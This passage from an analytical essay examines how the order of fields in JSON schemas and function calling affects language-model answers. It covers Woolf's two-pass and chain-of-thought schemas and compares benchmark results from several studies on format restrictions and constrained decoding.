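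Woolf's explanation is that the model "didn't get the hint from the answer". This is probably right, but the answer seems to have also clarified what the field meant, since after 382 it could hardly mean anything but "two". A model that understood the field but didn't yet know the number would have guessed a digit, such as "five". Instead, gpt-3.5-turbo named the unit of distance, perhaps because "units digit" is another term for the ones digit.

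### Four answers to the palindrome question

Woolf also uses field order for a trick he calls two-pass generation. He argues that a model gives a statistically average answer by default, and that asking it to improve the answer normally takes a second API call. If the form has a second field for an improved version, the model can write an answer and then improve it in one reply.

His test was to ask for a Python function that detects palindromes "as efficiently as possible". He made the same request in four ways.

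| How Woolf asked | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Plain request to ChatGPT | Removes punctuation and capitals, then compares the text with a reversed copy |
| Stack Overflow expert persona and a $500 tip | A two-pointer loop |
| Schema with one field, `code` | Compares the text with a reversed copy |
| Schema with `code`, then `optimized_code` | The reversed copy again, then a two-pointer loop |

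A two-pointer loop compares the first and last characters, moves inward one step at a time, and stops at the first mismatch. Woolf wanted this solution, and the second field produced it without a tip.

But the second field's description also introduced new wording, "algorithmically optimized code", and the prompt with the tip includes a similar phrase, "algorithmically efficient". The two requests that failed to produce the loop don't contain the word "algorithmically". That word may have been enough to make the model produce the textbook algorithm, with or without a first draft to improve. Woolf could have checked this by trying a schema with only the `optimized_code` field.

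Woolf also calls the loop "the correct optimal solution", which is only partly true. The loop and the one-line version both take time proportional to the length of the text. The loop needs almost no extra memory and can stop early, while the one-line version always builds a full reversed copy. But Python interprets each step of the loop separately, while the built-in reversal and comparison run as compiled code. On a long palindrome, where the loop can't stop early, the one-line version should be much faster.

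The loop also does less than ChatGPT's original answer. It rejects "A man, a plan, a canal, Panama!" because the first character is "A" and the last is an exclamation mark. Woolf acknowledges this in a footnote.

The benchmark comex wrote for the Hacker News discussion is a fair test of speed. It compares five functions: ChatGPT's original, that function without the cleaning step, the two-pointer loop, and two handwritten versions that compare the first half of the text with the reversed second half. For every length from 2 to 4,999 characters, it generates one palindrome and one copy with a single character changed, for a total of 9,996 strings. The two-pointer function would run its loop about nine million times in total, even with early stopping. The published file contains the code but no timings.

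### The reasoning schema

Woolf saved his most elaborate schema for last. It applies chain-of-thought prompting, an older technique in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, often after the instruction "Let's think step by step". The schema has a single list, `reasonings`, with at least five items, and the model chooses one of three forms for each item:

- a background, which sets up the question
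- a thought, with true-or-false fields for whether it is helpful and whether it is flawed
- an answer, with a score from 1 to 10 for how correct it is

The schema doesn't put the reasoning first, because it lets the model choose any form at any point. Woolf set the order in the system prompt, where he told the model to begin with a background and continue with thoughts and answers until an answer scored at least 8. In both of his examples, the first answer scored above 8 and the reply ended there, so the model never revised anything. Both replies also lacked the "FinalAnswer" that the prompt requested, which the schema doesn't include.

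The first puzzle was "23 shirts take 1 hour to dry outside, how long do 44 shirts take?" Woolf had seen GPT-4 get it wrong in a Twitter post. With the schema, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered one hour, provided there is enough space, and gave itself 9 out of 10. But it had already assumed in the background item that the number of shirts makes no difference, so the four thoughts that followed mostly added caveats. One of them correctly explained why scaling up the time would be wrong, and the model marked this thought as both helpful and flawed. It isn't clear whether "flawed" referred to the thought or to the mistake it described.

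In the second puzzle, a girl called Kayley has three brothers, each of whom has two sisters, and the model had to work out how many sisters she has. The answer is one, because Kayley is herself one of the two sisters. GPT-4 Turbo answered "one" and scored itself 10, but none of its four thoughts includes the step of counting Kayley as one of the two. The closest is that the brothers "must share the same sisters", which by itself could just as easily lead to the answer "two". The other thoughts are that the puzzle may be a trick, that the answer is not six, and that the puzzle tests logic more than arithmetic.

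The model may have taken the missing step internally or memorized the answer, since Woolf calls the puzzle "infamous". Either way, the written reasoning doesn't explain the result. Woolf didn't run either puzzle on GPT-4 Turbo without the schema, and he concedes that GPT-4 usually handles such questions easily. The two examples show that the model can fill in a complicated schema, but they provide almost no evidence that the schema improved its reasoning.

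### When the answer comes first

Much stronger evidence on order appeared by accident in August 2024, when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON on several tasks. The models tested included a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. One task was to join the last letters of four names, so "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca" becomes "oyaa". This is easy for a model that lists the letters first, but much harder for one that has to write the answer immediately.

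Tam and colleagues asked for a reason followed by an answer, but in JSON mode every reply from gpt-3.5-turbo to this task gave the answer first. The model scored 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in free text. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 29.9% in JSON mode and 76.6% in free text. They again attribute much of the loss on reasoning tasks to the order.

This supports Woolf's view that order matters but undermines his assumption that the model will follow the order he sets. JSON mode doesn't enforce a schema, and neither did function calling in 2023. A program that looks up each field by name would run the same way if the model had reversed them, so a developer who relies on a reasoning field should check the order in the raw output.

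Results differed on tasks that need little step-by-step reasoning. When choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash was 41.6% accurate in free text and 84.9% accurate in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by narrowing the possible answers.

### Adding a reasoning field

Lin tested a reasoning field on the same 48 workplace messages used in the experiment on definitions. Lin kept the definitions in the schema and added a required free-text field before the label.

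| Model and reasoning setting | Label only | Reasoning field, then label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, none | 77.1% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4, none | 80.0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, none | 53.8% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 82.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 81.7% | 99.2% |

The gains of 15 to 24 points amount to about 7 to 11 more correct messages out of 48. That is a large effect for such a simple change, and it was consistent across all five configurations. Lin left out the other five because they were already at or near 100%, so the average gain across all ten would be smaller.

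The field added 17.5 points for Sonnet at medium effort, which is surprising because that setting already lets the model reason before it replies. The setting alone made no real difference. Lin suggests that the structure of the schema matters as well as the amount of reasoning. Another possibility is that Sonnet did little reasoning on such short messages until the schema required it. Lin didn't try putting the same field after the label, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of order from that of adding a field.

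*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used harder problems, taking 100 competition questions from the most difficult level of a maths benchmark. Its prompts described progressively longer JSON forms. The longest also required a restatement of the problem, a difficulty estimate, lists of known and unknown values, possible pitfalls and several checks, all before the final answer.

| Model | Free text | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer | Approach and steps, then answer | Longest form |
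|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

GPT-4o's results support Woolf most clearly. Adding one reasoning field before the answer raised its score from 17% to 59%, about the same as its score in free text. The other three models did surprisingly well with the answer-only form, but nothing enforced that form, so they may have worked through the problem in ordinary text before writing the JSON.

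The last column suggests that schemas like Woolf's final one can hurt performance. The longest form puts the answer at the end, as he would advise, but three of the four models did much worse with it than with a single reasoning field. Haiku did worse mainly because 49% of its replies to this form hit a limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and hardly improved with a higher one. Fan argues that keeping to a complex format competes with solving the problem, and that only models with spare capacity can do both.

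Sonnet's result fits that theory, but it is uncertain because the model's score on the longest form fell from 93% to 60% and 63% when Fan later reran it. Sonnet's other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's servers and keeps the original 93%. Fan may be right, but developers can't choose which version of the service they get.

Fan also tested forced function calling, the method Woolf uses. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free text and only 10% when it had to call a function. Fan doesn't list the function's fields, even in the appendix, so we can't tell whether the function had a reasoning field or where the answer field came. The median reply was 328 tokens, far longer than a number alone, so there was probably room for some working. The result is a good reason to test forced function calling on hard problems before relying on it, but it doesn't show that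 Woolf's method would fail with a well-ordered schema.

When Fan let GPT-4o decide whether to call the function, it usually wrote ordinary text alongside the call and scored 57%, about the same as its free-text score. Woolf's method rules this out by forcing the call.

### Whether the format itself does harm

Tam and colleagues concluded more broadly that format restrictions reduce a model's ability to reason, and that stricter restrictions generally reduce it more. If so, a reasoning field would only partly offset the harm the format causes.

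Their own test of Structured Outputs doesn't fit this very well. With an enforced schema, GPT-4o-mini scored 86.1% on the last-letter task, compared with 76.0% in the looser JSON mode and 83.1% in free text. On school maths, it scored 91.7% with the schema and 94.6% in free text. On both tasks, it did better with the schema than in JSON mode, and about as well as in free text.

Will Kurt of .txt, a company that works on constrained decoding, published a rebuttal called *Say What You Mean* in November 2024. Kurt reran three of the reasoning tasks and got slightly higher scores with structure than without: 78% against 77% on school maths, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The company has a commercial interest in this result, and differences of 1 to 4 points are too small to show that structure improves reasoning. But the results do suggest that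 the severe losses came from how Tam and colleagues set up the comparison.

Two later studies tried to find out which part of the process causes the loss. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on maths, science and logic questions, using the same format instructions with and without constrained decoding, which enforces the format. The instructions alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcement accounted for only 1.6.

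Bad ordering can't explain this loss in the XML, Markdown and LaTeX versions, because their grammars require the reasoning before the answer. Lee and colleagues found a more likely cause, the length of the replies. About 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free-text replies to the same questions, and models were most likely to lose a correct answer when the length changed a lot. A model may write only a summary in a reasoning field, and so reason less than it would in an ordinary reply.

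Three of the four commercial models tested lost almost no performance when asked for a specific format, and sometimes improved. One was Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell by about 30 points with Fan's longest form. These results are compatible, since Haiku also did well in Fan's test when the form had only a reasoning field and an answer field.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further in defending enforcement. They prove that it can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning so far are all the same, and if the schema allows the correct answer. Under those conditions:

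p(correct, with enforcement) = p(correct, without enforcement) ÷ Z

At each token of the correct answer, the model assigns some total probability to the tokens allowed at that point, and Z is the product of these totals. Z can't be more than 1, so dividing by it can't reduce the probability. If the model puts 20% of its probability on invalid tokens at one step and none at the others, Z is 0.8 and a 40% chance of a correct answer becomes 50%.

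The proof covers only the answer, after the reasoning has been written. Enforcing a format on the reasoning itself could still make it better or worse, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments on eleven open models generally favour enforcement too, but their scoring exaggerates the benefit because it counts an answer as wrong if the program can't read it, even when the model has only wrapped correct JSON in a code block. Gemma 2 9B's score on school maths rose from 0% to 86.7% with enforcement, which must be largely because its answers became readable.

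They still found that reasoning inside JSON can be much worse than reasoning in free text. With enforcement and a `reason` field before the `answer`, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% on the last-letter task, compared with 71.0% when it reasoned in ordinary text and put only the answer in JSON. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.3% and 95.7% in the same two setups. The prompts were not identical, but the size of Llama's gap suggests that putting the reason first isn't enough for some small models.

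For hard problems, it is safer to let the model answer freely and then have it fill in the form. Lee and colleagues did this with two calls and found a significant improvement in 42 of 72 comparisons and a significant decline in only 2. The disadvantage is the cost of a second call, which Woolf's two-pass trick was meant to avoid. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a one-call version that starts enforcing the format only after the model has finished its free-text reasoning. This added fewer than 15 tokens to a reply, but it requires control over how the model generates text, which an ordinary API customer may not have.
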